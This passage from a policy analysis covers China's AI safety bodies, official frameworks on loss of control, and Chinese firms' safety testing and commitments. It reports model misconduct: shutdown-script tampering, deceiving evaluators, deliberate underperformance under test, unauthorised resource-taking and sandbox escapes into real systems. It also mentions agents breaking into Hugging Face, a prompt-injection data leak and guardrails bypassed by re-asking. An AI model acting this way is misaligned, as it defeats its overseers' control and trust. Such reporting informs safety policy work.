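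### The Beijing institute and other local bodies

Zeng's Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance looks more like a conventional safety institute than CnAISDA does, because it has a director and appears to test Chinese models. Its ForesightSafety Bench covers risks from autonomous AI agents and from AI used in science, as well as catastrophic and existential risks. The institute also contributed to the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*. But its formal mandate comes from Beijing's municipal government, and it has no evident authority over companies elsewhere in China.

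Zeng's institute is not on CnAISDA's list of members, which looks like a defeat for one of the rival bids. If so, the defeat was mild, because Zeng appears on CnAISDA's website as one of its leading figures, and researchers associated with his institute joined CnAISDA's members in workshops at WAIC 2026.

New bodies have continued to appear. On the day of CnAISDA's plenary, the WAIC organisers launched a Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, which would train people, coordinate policy work and provide "international public goods", according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Key global AI governance initiatives unveiled at WAIC 2025* (2025). Its work overlaps with CnAISDA's offer to help developing countries govern AI. So although CnAISDA gave foreigners a single point of contact, it did not make China's own institutions much simpler.

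### Little on record in 2026

CnAISDA's clearest activity in 2026 was a closed-door evening meeting on 18 July, during WAIC. Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance reports in *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026) that more than 70 people attended, including members of delegations from Britain, the United States, India and Singapore, and science officials from foreign embassies.

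Yao opened the meeting by naming three kinds of risk: misuse, loss of control over long tasks, and "cognitive erosion", which presumably means people losing the habit of thinking for themselves. He also presented a Tsinghua team's work on automated safety testing. A researcher from Shanghai AI Laboratory described a "maturity model" for AI safety, a type of scale usually used to grade how well developed an organisation's practices are. Participants then discussed how countries might recognise one another's standards and what role AI safety research institutions should have, so CnAISDA's own role was evidently still open to discussion seventeen months after its launch.

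The organisers promised more research on testing, more work on standards and closer ties with foreign institutes. But CnAISDA has no publicly known tests, papers or joint exercises in its own name for 2026, and no known formal role in regulation. Its members produced the work presented that evening. Contacts made through CnAISDA may have helped some of their other projects, but that would be hard to see from outside.

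Work that affected companies more directly took place elsewhere. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reported that CAICT had invited companies to register for its first safety assessments of 2026. In May, TC260's working group on AI safety discussed 16 proposed national standards with more than 350 representatives from over 200 organisations, according to Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026).

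### A victory for the advocates?

Singer and colleagues call CnAISDA a significant victory for the people who had long warned of catastrophic risk. No treaty obliged China to create it. A fairly small group adapted a British idea to Chinese politics and won official support within about fifteen months of Bletchley. The group also kept catastrophic risk in the founding proposals while other countries were dropping the subject. Singer and colleagues expect CnAISDA to matter mostly by giving its members and experts more political weight.

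Triolo is more hopeful still. After WAIC 2026 he argued that foreigners had been wrong to keep looking for a single Chinese institute, because a division of labour was emerging. Researchers in Shanghai were building tools to test models, while researchers in Beijing were working out which risks to test for and why. He accepts that nobody has yet combined this work into a trusted, independent national evaluator. That is a large concession, since providing one is much of the reason for having an institute.

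The same three authors who call CnAISDA a victory also make most of the case for seeing it mainly as a contact point for foreigners. Their later article for AI Frontiers describes it as more of an "engagement platform" than the supervision system many observers had expected after the Party's decision in July 2024. They think the government backed it mainly because it wanted to take part in international discussions. Its English-only website, its launch in Paris and the guest lists of its meetings support this view.

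The contact-point reading fits the evidence up to mid-2026 better. Singer and colleagues had proposed WAIC 2025 as an early test of CnAISDA's domestic influence, based on how seriously top leaders took frontier safety and whether concrete commitments followed. Premier Li Qiang's message there was much the same as the year before, and the revised company commitments were still voluntary and did not define the "frontier" risks they mentioned. Xi's remarks on loss of control a year later went further, but no public evidence connects them to CnAISDA.

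A contact point can still be useful. The British institute had approached Chinese organisations before CnAISDA existed, but an official in London who wants to compare test methods or report a dangerous flaw can now start with the network. The advocates probably could not have won much more in early 2025, when DeepSeek's success had just made Chinese leaders keener on rapid AI development. An institute that could delay a model's release would have been much harder to get.

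## Have the advocates changed official policy?

In 2021, official concern about losing control of AI was limited to one clause in a list of ethical norms from a science ministry committee. By September 2026, TC260 was describing models that refuse to shut down and deceive the people who test them, and Xi had spoken publicly about loss of control. Policy has clearly moved towards the advocates' views. But very little of the new language requires companies to do anything, and while it is plausible that the advocates contributed to the change, it is hard to prove.

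### The record from 2021 to 2026

Sheehan regards the 2021 norms as the first hint that worries about frontier safety were entering policy. Reuters went through many of the later texts in September 2026, in an article that ran as The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) and, in a fuller version under the same title, in The Standard. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* covers two texts from autumn 2025, and the newest major text is TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). These are the main documents and speeches, with the words in each that come closest to catastrophic risk:

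| Date | Text | Closest wording | Force | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sept 2021 | Ethical norms, science ministry's expert committee | "ensure that AI is always under human control" | Soft law from one ministry | Sheehan |
| Oct 2023 | Global AI Governance Initiative | "ensure that AI always remains under human control" | Diplomatic proposal | Sheehan |
| July 2024 | Third Plenum decision | "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence" | Commits officials, not companies | Sheehan |
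| Sept 2024 | Framework 1.0 | Future AI might seek power and compete with people for control | Voluntary | The Straits Times |
| Sept 2025 | Framework 2.0 | "trusted application, preventing loss of control" | Voluntary | The Straits Times |
| Sept 2025 | Emergency-response guide | Nothing on loss of control | Voluntary | Concordia AI |
| Oct 2025 | Revised Cybersecurity Law, Article 20 | Nothing specific; better risk monitoring and oversight | Law, but no new duty for developers | Concordia AI |
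| May 2026 | Policy on AI agents | "operational loss of control" | Joint policy of three agencies | The Standard |
| July 2026 | Xi's WAIC speech | "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" | Sets direction | MIRI |
| 1 Sept 2026 | Remarks by Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official | Vigilance about frontier models that bypass sandboxes and attack real systems | None | The Standard |
| 14 Sept 2026 | Framework 3.0 | Study shared norms for "catastrophic risks" (灾难性风险) | Voluntary | TC260 |
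| In drafting | National standard on agent safety | Not settled | Mandatory once in force | The Standard |

The Cybersecurity Law is the only statute here, and its new article is in a chapter on what the state will support and promote. In the article, the government promises to support AI research, help supply data and computing power, and improve ethics guidelines and risk monitoring. The Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* points out that the article gives later AI rules a basis in statute, which may become its main use.

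TC260's guide to emergency response covers three kinds of incident: harmful or illegal content, damage to data, and cyberattacks. It has four levels of severity, and one example at the top level is large-scale misinformation that threatens national security. A company that follows the guide will have a response team, regular drills, a way to suspend its service and a way to contact the regulator. It would also need these if it lost control of a model, which is the main reason Concordia AI values the guide.

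The CAC, the NDRC and the industry ministry issued the May 2026 policy on agents, which are AI systems that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. It lists "operational loss of control" alongside data poisoning, algorithm manipulation and system vulnerabilities. Here the phrase probably means an agent doing something its user did not want, rather than humanity losing control of AI. Under the policy, developers should get better at detecting, blocking and reversing such behaviour, and users should keep the final say. Reuters calls the document "guidelines" in one version of its article and "rules" in the other, so it is unclear whether it is binding. The planned standard would be mandatory, and Brian Tse of Concordia AI told Reuters that it would be the world's first of its kind.

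None of the three frameworks is legally binding. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, treat version 2.0 as evidence of how China's policy experts think and a possible preview of future standards and regulations. Poe Zhao, a technology analyst interviewed for The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*, notes that version 3.0 calls for developers to check safety during training but gives independent evaluators no legal right to observe. The binding rules on generative AI do let regulators inspect training data and algorithms, but they apply only to companies that offer a service to the public in mainland China. A developer that trained a dangerous model and kept it for its own use would largely fall outside them.

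Ng's *AI Policy in China* arranges the country's AI policy in layers, from binding regulations down to voluntary standards. Almost everything official about loss of control is near the bottom. Chinese regulators can produce a binding rule within months when they know what they want, so slow procedure does not explain this. The CAC published draft rules on AI companions in December 2025, and the final version, which forbids virtual partners for minors, took effect on 15 July 2026, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*.

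### How the loss-of-control passage changed

TC260 published version 1.0 of the framework in September 2024, during the CAC's annual cybersecurity week, as Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17* reported. The committee wrote that it could not rule out a future AI that obtains resources on its own, copies itself, becomes self-aware and seeks power, and that such an AI might compete with people for control. The committee did not say when this might happen, and developers could do little with the warning.

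A year later, version 2.0 kept the scenario and added a trigger, a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence. It also made the worry one of the framework's governing principles and gave more attention to the misuse of AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Expert commentary on the CAC's website linked the new principle to human survival and to a scenario of AI "breaking loose". One commentator, Wang Yingchun of Shanghai AI Laboratory, called the change a "major leap" in governance logic, according to China Daily.

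Much of the new material in version 3.0 concerns systems that already exist. In the preface, TC260 writes that AI is already showing signs of recursive self-improvement, and that people should watch whether its speed and direction will exceed their ability to foresee and control it. The list of model risks now includes models that take permissions and resources without authorisation, hide their real abilities, deceive evaluators and refuse instructions. A separate box describes cases reported by the industry in which some models rewrote or disabled a shutdown script to keep working. Others noticed that they were being tested and deliberately did worse, or broke out of an isolated environment into real outside systems to raise their scores.

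The newer passages are much more useful to a standards writer because a laboratory can check whether a model tampers with a shutdown script, while self-awareness is nearly impossible to test for. They also depend less on any particular theory about superintelligence.

The list of other risks also grew. TC260 counts a foreign cut-off of chips and software among AI's inherent safety risks, and blames countries that use export controls. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고* also found references to ideological security, "cognitive warfare", threats to cultural diversity and a right not to have to take sides between countries. In the general principles, TC260 still describes promoting innovation as the "first priority" (第一要务) and promises room for error in regulatory sandboxes, where companies can try out new products under looser rules. In the same paragraph, it briefly proposes studying common norms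 for dealing with catastrophic risk.

### No AI law yet

China's legislature, the National People's Congress, included AI legislation in its work plans for 2025 and 2026 but had published no official draft, according to The Legal 500. In *AI Safety in China #21*, Concordia AI interpreted the plans as a sign that lawmakers wanted to proceed carefully and spread AI rules across a wider set of laws. Officials have since sounded more eager to legislate. Sun Xiaobo, who oversees AI at the foreign ministry, told a United Nations meeting in August 2026 that China was speeding up research on broader legislation, and an NDRC official said much the same in November. MLex's *China signals tailored approach to AI law as new risks mount* reported that Wang Hongyu, a senior legislative official, had signalled a tailored approach. That may mean something narrower than one comprehensive code.

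In April 2026, two articles in state media argued against a unified AI law, saying that conditions for one were "not ripe" and that a systematic law was "not advisable" because it would be too rigid for a fast-moving technology.

Legal scholars have pushed hard to get extreme risks into the discussion. A group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, preparing the fourth version of its model law, wants developers to monitor, assess and prevent catastrophes that could result from technical loss of control or cascading failures. A second group, around the China University of Political Science and Law, has called for emergency procedures and accountability for extreme risks in an article that state media reshared widely. Concordia AI thinks the two groups' work is converging in both content and authors. A third draft, 13 pages long, came from Nanjing University in April 2026. It leaves most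 details to later regulations, and its high-risk list mainly covers areas such as courts, hiring, finance and healthcare.

The lead drafters of the two older proposals also published an article in *Science* in 2025 with staff from Alibaba and DeepSeek. Together they praised China's rules for exempting research and open-source releases but wanted "a more cautious approach" to frontier models, where misuse could be extreme. Until the legislature publishes a text, nobody can say whether the scholars have persuaded it.

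The Supreme People's Court ruled in September 2026 that producers and sellers of AI systems can be liable for harm to people or property, according to an article in the newspaper *Al Bayan* by Samm Sacks, a fellow at the think tank New America. Yao, Xue and Zhang Ya-Qin had asked for something similar in their 2023 paper with Western scientists, though their proposal concerned foreseeable harm from frontier models. The ruling covers issues from self-driving cars to unfair pricing, and ordinary consumer protection explains it just as well as the advocates' influence does.

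### Testing for influence

Three facts help to distinguish influence from coincidence: whether advocates made the point before officials did, whether officials use the advocates' wording, especially unusual wording, and whether an advocate sat on the body that wrote the text. Any one of these alone is weak evidence, particularly the first, because advocates raised nearly every issue before officials did.

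| Change | Said first by advocates? | Matching words? | Advocate on the drafting body? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical norms, 2021 | Yes, by Huang, Yao and Gao | Only in general terms | Yes, Xue was chair |
| Global AI Governance Initiative, 2023 | Yes | Almost the same as the 2021 norms | Unknown |
| Third Plenum decision, 2024 | Yes | No | Unknown |
| Framework 1.0, 2024 | Yes | Partly, with Gao's 2021 paper | Unknown |
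| Framework 2.0, 2025 | Yes | Partly | Leading laboratories and universities contributed |
| Emergency-response guide, 2025 | Yes, as a call for emergency plans | No | Unknown |
| Cybersecurity Law, 2025 | Only as a general call for rules | No | Unknown |
| Policy on agents, May 2026 | Yes, by Zhang Ya-Qin in December 2025 | Weakly | Unknown |
| Xi's speech, July 2026 | Yes | Yes, on human control | Unknown |
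| Wang Lihong's remarks, Sept 2026 | Yes, in general terms | Closer to that summer's news | Unknown |
| Framework 3.0, Sept 2026 | Yes | Yes, on deception and self-improvement | Zhou chairs a TC260 group; his part in the text is unknown |
| Mandatory agent standard | Yes, as a call for binding rules | Too early to tell | Unknown |

The last column is the weakest part of the case that advocates changed official policy. Advocates published most of these ideas before they appeared in policy, but so did many foreigners, and outsiders rarely know who drafted the policies.

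In their paper, Gao and his co-authors listed "uncontrollability of consciousness" as a source of danger, and TC260 wrote in version 1.0 of the framework in 2024 that AI might become self-aware and then seek power. Western safety researchers usually leave consciousness out of the argument, because a system could pursue a harmful goal without being conscious. This similarity suggests that the framework's drafters drew on Chinese discussions of AGI rather than translating a foreign document. They may not have read Gao, though, since self-aware machines are also common in films and newspaper articles.

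Versions 2.0 and 3.0 together cover all five subjects of the red lines from the 2024 Beijing dialogue, though officials may not have taken them from the dialogue. Both versions treat these subjects as risks to manage, whereas the dialogue called for forbidding them. They also leave out the dialogue's demand that developers prove a model is safe.

### "Human control", from a committee to Xi

The phrase "human control" is the strongest case for the advocates' influence. Xue, now one of the country's leading advocates, chaired the expert committee that put it into the ethical norms in September 2021. Two years later, Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative contained almost the same words. DLA Piper's *China releases AI safety governance framework* (2024) notes that TC260 then wrote version 1.0 of its framework to carry out that initiative. Version 2.0 added the principle about preventing loss of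 control.

In January 2026, Xi warned the Politburo about loss of control during a session on future technologies in general, and in July he applied the idea to AI at WAIC. DigiChina considers the explicit term "loss of control" (失控) the new element, because officials had long spoken of "controllable" AI, an ambiguous term.

By then, wording was also passing from China's leaders to the committee. At WAIC, according to MIRI, Xi called for "laws and regulations, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems" to prevent abuse and malicious use. In September TC260 evidently followed him, listing the same four items in the same order and for the same purposes in the loss-of-control principle of version 3.0. It ended the sentence with the words about keeping AI under human control.

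There is also slight evidence that ideas moved the other way, from technical experts to the leadership. Xi told WAIC to pay attention to "intrinsic and derivative" risks, categories that TC260 was already using. The Chinese legal scholar Wen Yuheng, whose account of the three versions appears in OhmyNews, says that version 1.0 dealt with intrinsic risks and version 2.0 added derivative ones, such as effects on jobs and ethics. Xi's speechwriters probably borrowed the categories from the standards experts or from officials who had read their work. If so, a technical committee's terms reached Xi within a year. This influence is modest, but it is better supported than most of the alternatives.

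The longer chain of influence, from Xue to Xi, is uncertain at several points. Xue led the committee in 2021, but his known warnings about catastrophic AI date from 2023. He may have held the same view earlier, or he may have begun to worry about extinction only after the committee included the clause as a sensible ethical principle.

The phrase is also too common to prove that anyone copied it, since Chinese diplomats use it when discussing weapons. Ma Zhaoxu, a vice foreign minister, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that AI must stay under human control at all times, and in the same speech urged the major powers to avoid an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons. In another statement in MIRI's collection, China referred to "risks beyond human control", called for preventing "autonomous machine killing", and asked that people always be able to "press the stop button at critical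 moments". An official drafting Xi's initiative in 2023 could have taken the words from arms control just as easily as from an ethics committee.

The science ministry is a plausible link between the two texts. It oversaw Xue's committee and sent its vice minister, Wu Zhaohui, to Bletchley a few weeks after Xi announced the initiative, so it was evidently involved in AI diplomacy that autumn. Someone there could easily have supplied the sentence, but no memo or interview has yet confirmed that anyone did.

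Finally, China's leaders and AI safety researchers may mean different things by the same phrase. DigiChina found it unclear from the speech, or from other policy signals, whether the leaders worry about alignment in the way the researchers do. Still, a clause written by an advisory committee has stayed in official use for five years, and its meaning has become more specific.

### Zhou Bowen's working group

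Zhou Bowen's role at TC260 is easier to interpret because it is a formal one in the body that writes the standards. The committee set up its AI safety working group, WG9, on 20 March 2026 and made him chair. Until then, a special group for emerging technologies had handled AI safety together with subjects such as quantum computing. At WG9's first meeting, Zhou called for early work on frontier risks and for international cooperation, such as countries recognising one another's test results.

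Four other institutions have a say through his vice-chairs: the national cyber emergency team (CNCERT), CAICT, a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, and the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center. Wei Kai, the vice-chair from CAICT, has spoken about red lines, and in February CAICT added deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse to its safety benchmark. But the tests it announced for the first half of the year covered only some of these risks, and Concordia AI has reported that CAICT gives loss of control a medium-to-low priority.

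TC260's priorities for 2026 do not look much like Zhou's speech. The committee named six in April: classifying and grading AI applications, assessing how mature a developer's safety practices are, human-like chatbots, agents, guardrails, and data protection. Agents are the closest to frontier safety, but a TC260 report from the spring identified 11 threats in that area that were mostly near-term, such as data leaks and unauthorised use of tools. The report also proposed limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for people to intervene. It recommended eight new standards, six of them within one or two years.

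Standards committees usually start with what their members can agree on, and WG9 was only a few weeks old when TC260 published the list. TC260's next standards plan will be a better test. The existing plan dates from January 2025, when Concordia AI noted that the country's technical standards plans had begun to include frontier risks. A new plan could turn version 3.0's passages on deception and shutdown into measurable requirements, or leave them out. TC260 has left out such material before, when it dropped long-term risks from the draft national standard on generative AI.

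Concordia AI has also joined WG9, so it has some reason to present the group as important in its reports.

The CAC supervised the drafting of version 3.0, and OhmyNews counts 26 drafting organisations. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) names two of them, the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and a data and technology centre of the CAC. Zhou's chairmanship therefore does not mean that he wrote the framework. If his group contributed the passages on deception, it was one of many contributors.

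### Other reasons for the change

China's security agencies have their own reasons to fear powerful AI, independently of academic advocates. Chen Yixin, the state security minister, wrote on 13 September 2026 that American models such as Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously endanger China's critical infrastructure. According to Sacks, he also described AI as an instrument of "cognitive warfare" and a direct threat to political and ideological security. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20* had already reported that AI safety was gaining ground in national security planning in early 2025. TC260, itself a cybersecurity committee, launched version 3.0 of its safety framework at the opening of Cybersecurity Week in Jinan, according to China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026).

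The security agencies' aims explain much of version 3.0, especially its long treatment of cyberattacks and its complaint about supply chains. They explain less of version 1.0, because its hypothetical self-aware AI had little to do with any agency's daily work in 2024. Security experts and safety advocates also now overlap. For example, Li Yan, who directs an institute at a leading national security think tank, warned in 2025 about people losing control of self-learning AI systems.

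Diplomacy is another motive, because TC260's framework let Beijing look responsible while giving up very little. Xi announced his initiative shortly before the Bletchley summit, and in January 2025 one of China's seven top leaders warned the World Economic Forum in Davos against unrestrained AI competition. TC260 released version 3.0 of the framework, with a complete English text, days before Xi's visit to Washington. The next day a foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, cited the new framework when reporters asked him about American scientists' fears, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026).

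But TC260 also included detailed safety guidelines for developers, operators and users, which a text written only for foreigners would not need. Xi's January warning also had a domestic audience, the Politburo. The diplomatic motive helps explain when China publishes these texts and how it presents them abroad, but it explains less about domestic standards work.

Events are probably the strongest rival explanation, especially for 2026. Early that year OpenClaw, an AI agent, spread quickly in China. On 5 February the industry ministry warned through its vulnerability database of "relatively high security risks" in some versions. In mid-March CNCERT explained how instructions hidden in a web page could make the agent leak data. A week later the Ministry of State Security issued a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", which had over a million views on the social network RedNote. TC260 drafted a guide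 to installing, using and removing OpenClaw.

WG9, the 90-page report and the joint policy on agents all came within about three months of the first warning. The alarm cannot be the whole cause, because Chinese bodies were already drafting standards for agents, and 13 companies had signed commitments on agent safety in early February. Concordia AI expected OpenClaw to speed up this work, which seems right. The warnings described ordinary dangers, such as leaks, malicious plug-ins and misunderstood instructions, so OpenClaw gives officials a reason to regulate agents but not to fear superintelligence.

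Officials could have learned about models escaping their sandboxes without advocates, from incidents abroad that had been in the news for weeks. In July 2026 OpenAI agents that had escaped a test broke into the model repository Hugging Face, and in August a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, got past a British testing sandbox. Wang Lihong's warning on 1 September, about frontier models that leave their sandboxes and attack real production systems, reads like a description of the July break-in, as does the last case in TC260's box.

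Sacks argues that Chinese rules often follow domestic incidents, because the Party has to show some response to public demands. In Trivium China's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, Kendra Schaefer discusses how a major security incident could change Beijing's approach to open-weight releases. On both accounts, a single incident could lead to policy changes that years of advice have not produced.

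### What is shown and what is plausible

The public record shows that officials find the advocates useful enough to give Xue and Zhou formal posts, and that official texts now describe the dangers the advocates had described earlier. Each version of the framework covers these dangers in more detail.

The advocates plausibly caused particular changes, but this has not been shown. The best candidate is version 1.0. By September 2024, senior Chinese scientists had spent a year and a half giving speeches, issuing joint statements and holding forums, and there was a lively debate abroad. No agent had yet alarmed Chinese regulators, no model had broken into a company, and the security agencies had little to gain from a passage on machines that seek power. The 2026 texts are much weaker evidence, because the security agencies, the diplomats and the news all gave officials other reasons to make the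 same changes.

Sheehan ranks the causes similarly. On ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, he said that official thinking had changed largely in response to the technology itself, but also because groups within China had promoted these issues and had some success with the leadership. He added that the leaders had opened the subject for discussion but had not made up their minds. Geopolitechs is more sceptical, writing in *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* that much of the academic debate has had limited influence on policymaking.

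The sceptics are right about binding rules. By late 2026, no binding Chinese rule required frontier developers to test for loss of control before releasing a model. The advocates have had the most influence on new policy language that imposed no burden on companies. The mandatory standard on agents could be the first exception if its drafters require that agents not resist shutdown.

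## What do Chinese AI companies do about safety?

No binding Chinese rule requires developers to test their models for loss of control, so most of what companies do about catastrophic risk is voluntary. Until 2025 they mostly signed general commitments and published little about how they carried them out. In the second half of 2026, Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) delayed an open release on safety grounds, Moonshot removed dangerous data from a model's training, and ByteDance set up a safety department. These are real changes, but outside tests suggest that safeguards on Chinese models still lag well behind the models' abilities.

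Chinese companies already test their models extensively before launch. In ChinaTalk's *China’s Mythos Moment* (2026), Sheehan recalls that in 2023 companies held models back for three to six months while regulators wrote rules for generative AI and worked through the first approvals. Approval has since become more like registration, but developers must still run and submit a long series of tests, and they spend most of the testing time on political and social content. Companies therefore have staff and procedures for checking models before release, and officials could add tests for cyberattack or weapons risks without building a new system.

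### What the companies promised

The commitments that 17 Chinese companies endorsed in December 2024 came from the AI Industry Alliance, an industry body that works closely with CAICT. According to Concordia AI, the signatories included DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax, Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei. They promised to:

- give resources to dedicated safety teams
- test models rigorously, for example through red teaming
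- protect data better
- secure the software and hardware that AI runs on
- be more transparent and allow outside oversight
- research frontier safety, particularly for agents and robots

CAICT asked the companies to send details by 15 March 2025, including how they organised their safety teams and which datasets they used for testing. It also encouraged them to share their methods of evaluating risk, and pointed to OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety frameworks as examples. Companies face no penalty for ignoring any of this. They also did not agree on what would make a model too dangerous to release, so a signatory could find a serious danger in testing, reduce it slightly, release the model and still claim to have kept its commitments.

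Zhipu had already accepted a stricter obligation at the Seoul summit, where the British and South Korean governments announced the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments* (2024). Companies that signed agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them. They also agreed to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit in February 2025. Three Chinese firms had signed by early 2025.

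It is easy to check whether a company has published its thresholds. In December 2025, METR counted twelve companies that had published frontier safety policies. They were from the United States, Canada, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, and none were from China. Zhipu had evidently missed its deadline by at least ten months.

In *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, Colville, who now works at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, finds that many Chinese laboratories withhold details of their internal safety tests and have no whistleblower policy. Their technical papers do report some containment failures in testing, such as agents that exploited network access or crashed internal systems. Chinese rules from 2025 require companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities but not to the public. CAICT may therefore know much more than outsiders about how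 well companies are keeping their promises.

### A framework with red lines

Chinese companies that want to set thresholds can copy a domestic example, the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, which Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published in July 2025. The laboratory's companion study, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), applied the framework to seven areas: cyber offence, biological and chemical risks, persuasion and manipulation, AI research that escapes human control, strategic deception, self-replication, and collusion between AI systems.

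For each area the authors consider where a model will run, who or what might cause harm, and which abilities would make the harm possible. They use two thresholds. A "yellow line" is an early warning, and a "red line" marks a risk that nobody should accept. The two lines divide models into three zones:

| Zone | What the developer should do |
|---|---|
| Green, below the yellow line | Deploy as normal and keep monitoring |
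| Yellow, between the lines | Strengthen safeguards and control who can use the model |
| Red, beyond the red line | Suspend development, deployment or both |

The last row is stricter than anything in the 17 companies' commitments, and close to what Zhipu promised in Seoul.

In the 2025 study, no model crossed a red line. No model crossed the yellow line for cyber offence or uncontrolled AI research, but most crossed it for persuasion. The researchers could not rule out that most models were also in the yellow zone for biological and chemical risks. Their tests could not show much more than that, because they had run no experiments with real attackers or in real biology laboratories.

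The cyber result went out of date quickly. In late 2025, seven frontier models still failed to get past real defences such as web application firewalls in PACEbench, a test by Shanghai AI Laboratory and two partners, described by Concordia AI. By August 2026, Z.ai was reporting that its new model could link several steps of an attack. A company relying on last year's green rating would have missed this change.

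No commercial Chinese developer is publicly known to have adopted the framework. Shanghai AI Laboratory wrote it and has applied it to its own and other developers' models, but cannot order Alibaba or DeepSeek to stop when a model reaches the red zone. Concordia also has an interest in the framework, since it helped write it and measures companies on the risks the framework covers.

### What the tests find

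CAICT has published the most detailed results on specific Chinese models. In July 2025 it tested 15 open-source coding models, of which, according to ChinAI, nine were from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. CAICT rated two of them high risk, nine medium, three low and one "controllable". People without expertise obtained working attack code in 32.7 percent of attempts, and 9.5 percent of the outputs could have done real harm without any changes. When testers used more advanced methods to get around the safeguards, the models refused less than 40 percent of the time. The models resisted 53.7 percent of requests to rewrite existing code for malicious purposes.

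These results are useful because CAICT is a Chinese state body with little reason to make Chinese models look bad. But it also has reason to be gentle, since it relies on the AI Industry Alliance to get companies to take part. It published most of its results without naming the models, so they are little help to a buyer choosing between Qwen and GLM. Companies volunteer for its 2026 tests, which end with certificates and published results, so a developer that expected to do badly could presumably stay away.

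CAICT still spends much of its effort on content. In a joint test with the financial technology company Ant Group, it found that 6 percent of DeepSeek R1's reasoning touched on sensitive categories, and called this a new type of content security risk. CAICT notes that foreign tests emphasise frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese tests focus on whether models comply with domestic laws, policies and values.

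Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform focuses on catastrophic risks. It tests Chinese and foreign models for dangerous abilities and for safeguards, then combines the results into a risk index for areas such as cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control. In May 2026, Concordia reported that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August, it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold.

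The two reports are compatible, because risk can rise if models' abilities grow faster than safeguards improve. Part of the jump may come from changes to the tests, since Concordia launched version 2.0 of the platform in July. Concordia describes the platform as independent, which is true in the sense that Concordia does not build models, but it campaigns for more safety work and so benefits when risk indices go up. CAICT's findings on cyber misuse make the general rise in risk believable.

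Foreign evaluators have been harsher. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* gave Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) and DeepSeek a D and Alibaba Cloud a D-minus. Z.ai and DeepSeek had both failed in the July 2025 edition. Nationality does not explain all of the gap, since Meta also got a D in December and the highest grade, shared by Anthropic and OpenAI, was only a C-plus. The institute acknowledged in July that it grades companies partly on self-governance and public disclosure, which are much less common in Chinese corporate culture, and that Chinese companies rely on them less because the state already regulates them. The index is better evidence of what companies disclose than of how their models behave. The institute also organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause, so it is not a neutral grader.

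Direct tests avoid that problem. The British AI Security Institute found that users could get past DeepSeek's cybersecurity guardrails by asking again, according to ASPI's *AI Under Heaven—01*. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* covered an evaluation that put Z.ai's GLM-5.2 only a few months behind the best American models on capability but far behind on safety. This result is awkward for companies that often say they build in safety alongside capability.

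### Z.ai delays a release

Z.ai released its next model, GLM-5.3, on 14 August 2026. At first it was available only through Z.ai's own coding products and its API, which lets other software send requests to the model on the company's servers. Z.ai withheld the weights, the trained parameters users need to run the model themselves, for about two weeks of safety evaluation and hardening. A Concordia researcher quoted in ChinaTechNews' *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) believed that no Chinese laboratory had previously cited safety publicly as the reason for delaying an open release.

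The company had a specific reason for caution. It had kept the base model of GLM-5.2 and expanded the later stages of training, and cyber skills had improved faster than it expected. My Big Plunge's *China’s Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows* gives the company's figures:

| Z.ai's own test results | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 77.2% | 84.5% |
| ExploitBench | 24.4% | 54.4% |
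| ExploitGym, tasks completed in two hours | 29 | 105 |
| ExploitGym, tasks completed in six hours | 39 | 130 |

Z.ai adjusted the time budgets for each model's speed, so they do not represent actual elapsed time. No independent evaluator had confirmed the scores at launch. A company selling a cybersecurity product also benefits from describing it as almost too powerful to release.

Z.ai screened risky requests to GLM-5.3, monitored the model's work and trained it to refuse malicious tasks. Only the refusal training is part of the weights, so anyone who downloads the model and runs it on their own machines can leave out the screening and monitoring, and can try to train away the refusals. The licence helps a little. According to IlSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell'AI* (2026), companies that offer the model as a service need a security review by Z.ai if their revenue exceeds a set amount.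 This requirement covers large cloud businesses, which are not the most likely attackers.

Z.ai's two-week delay was modest, but it set a precedent. A competitor that releases a similar model without an evaluation period now has to explain why. The delay also showed that a Chinese lab could hold back its weights temporarily without abandoning its open strategy.

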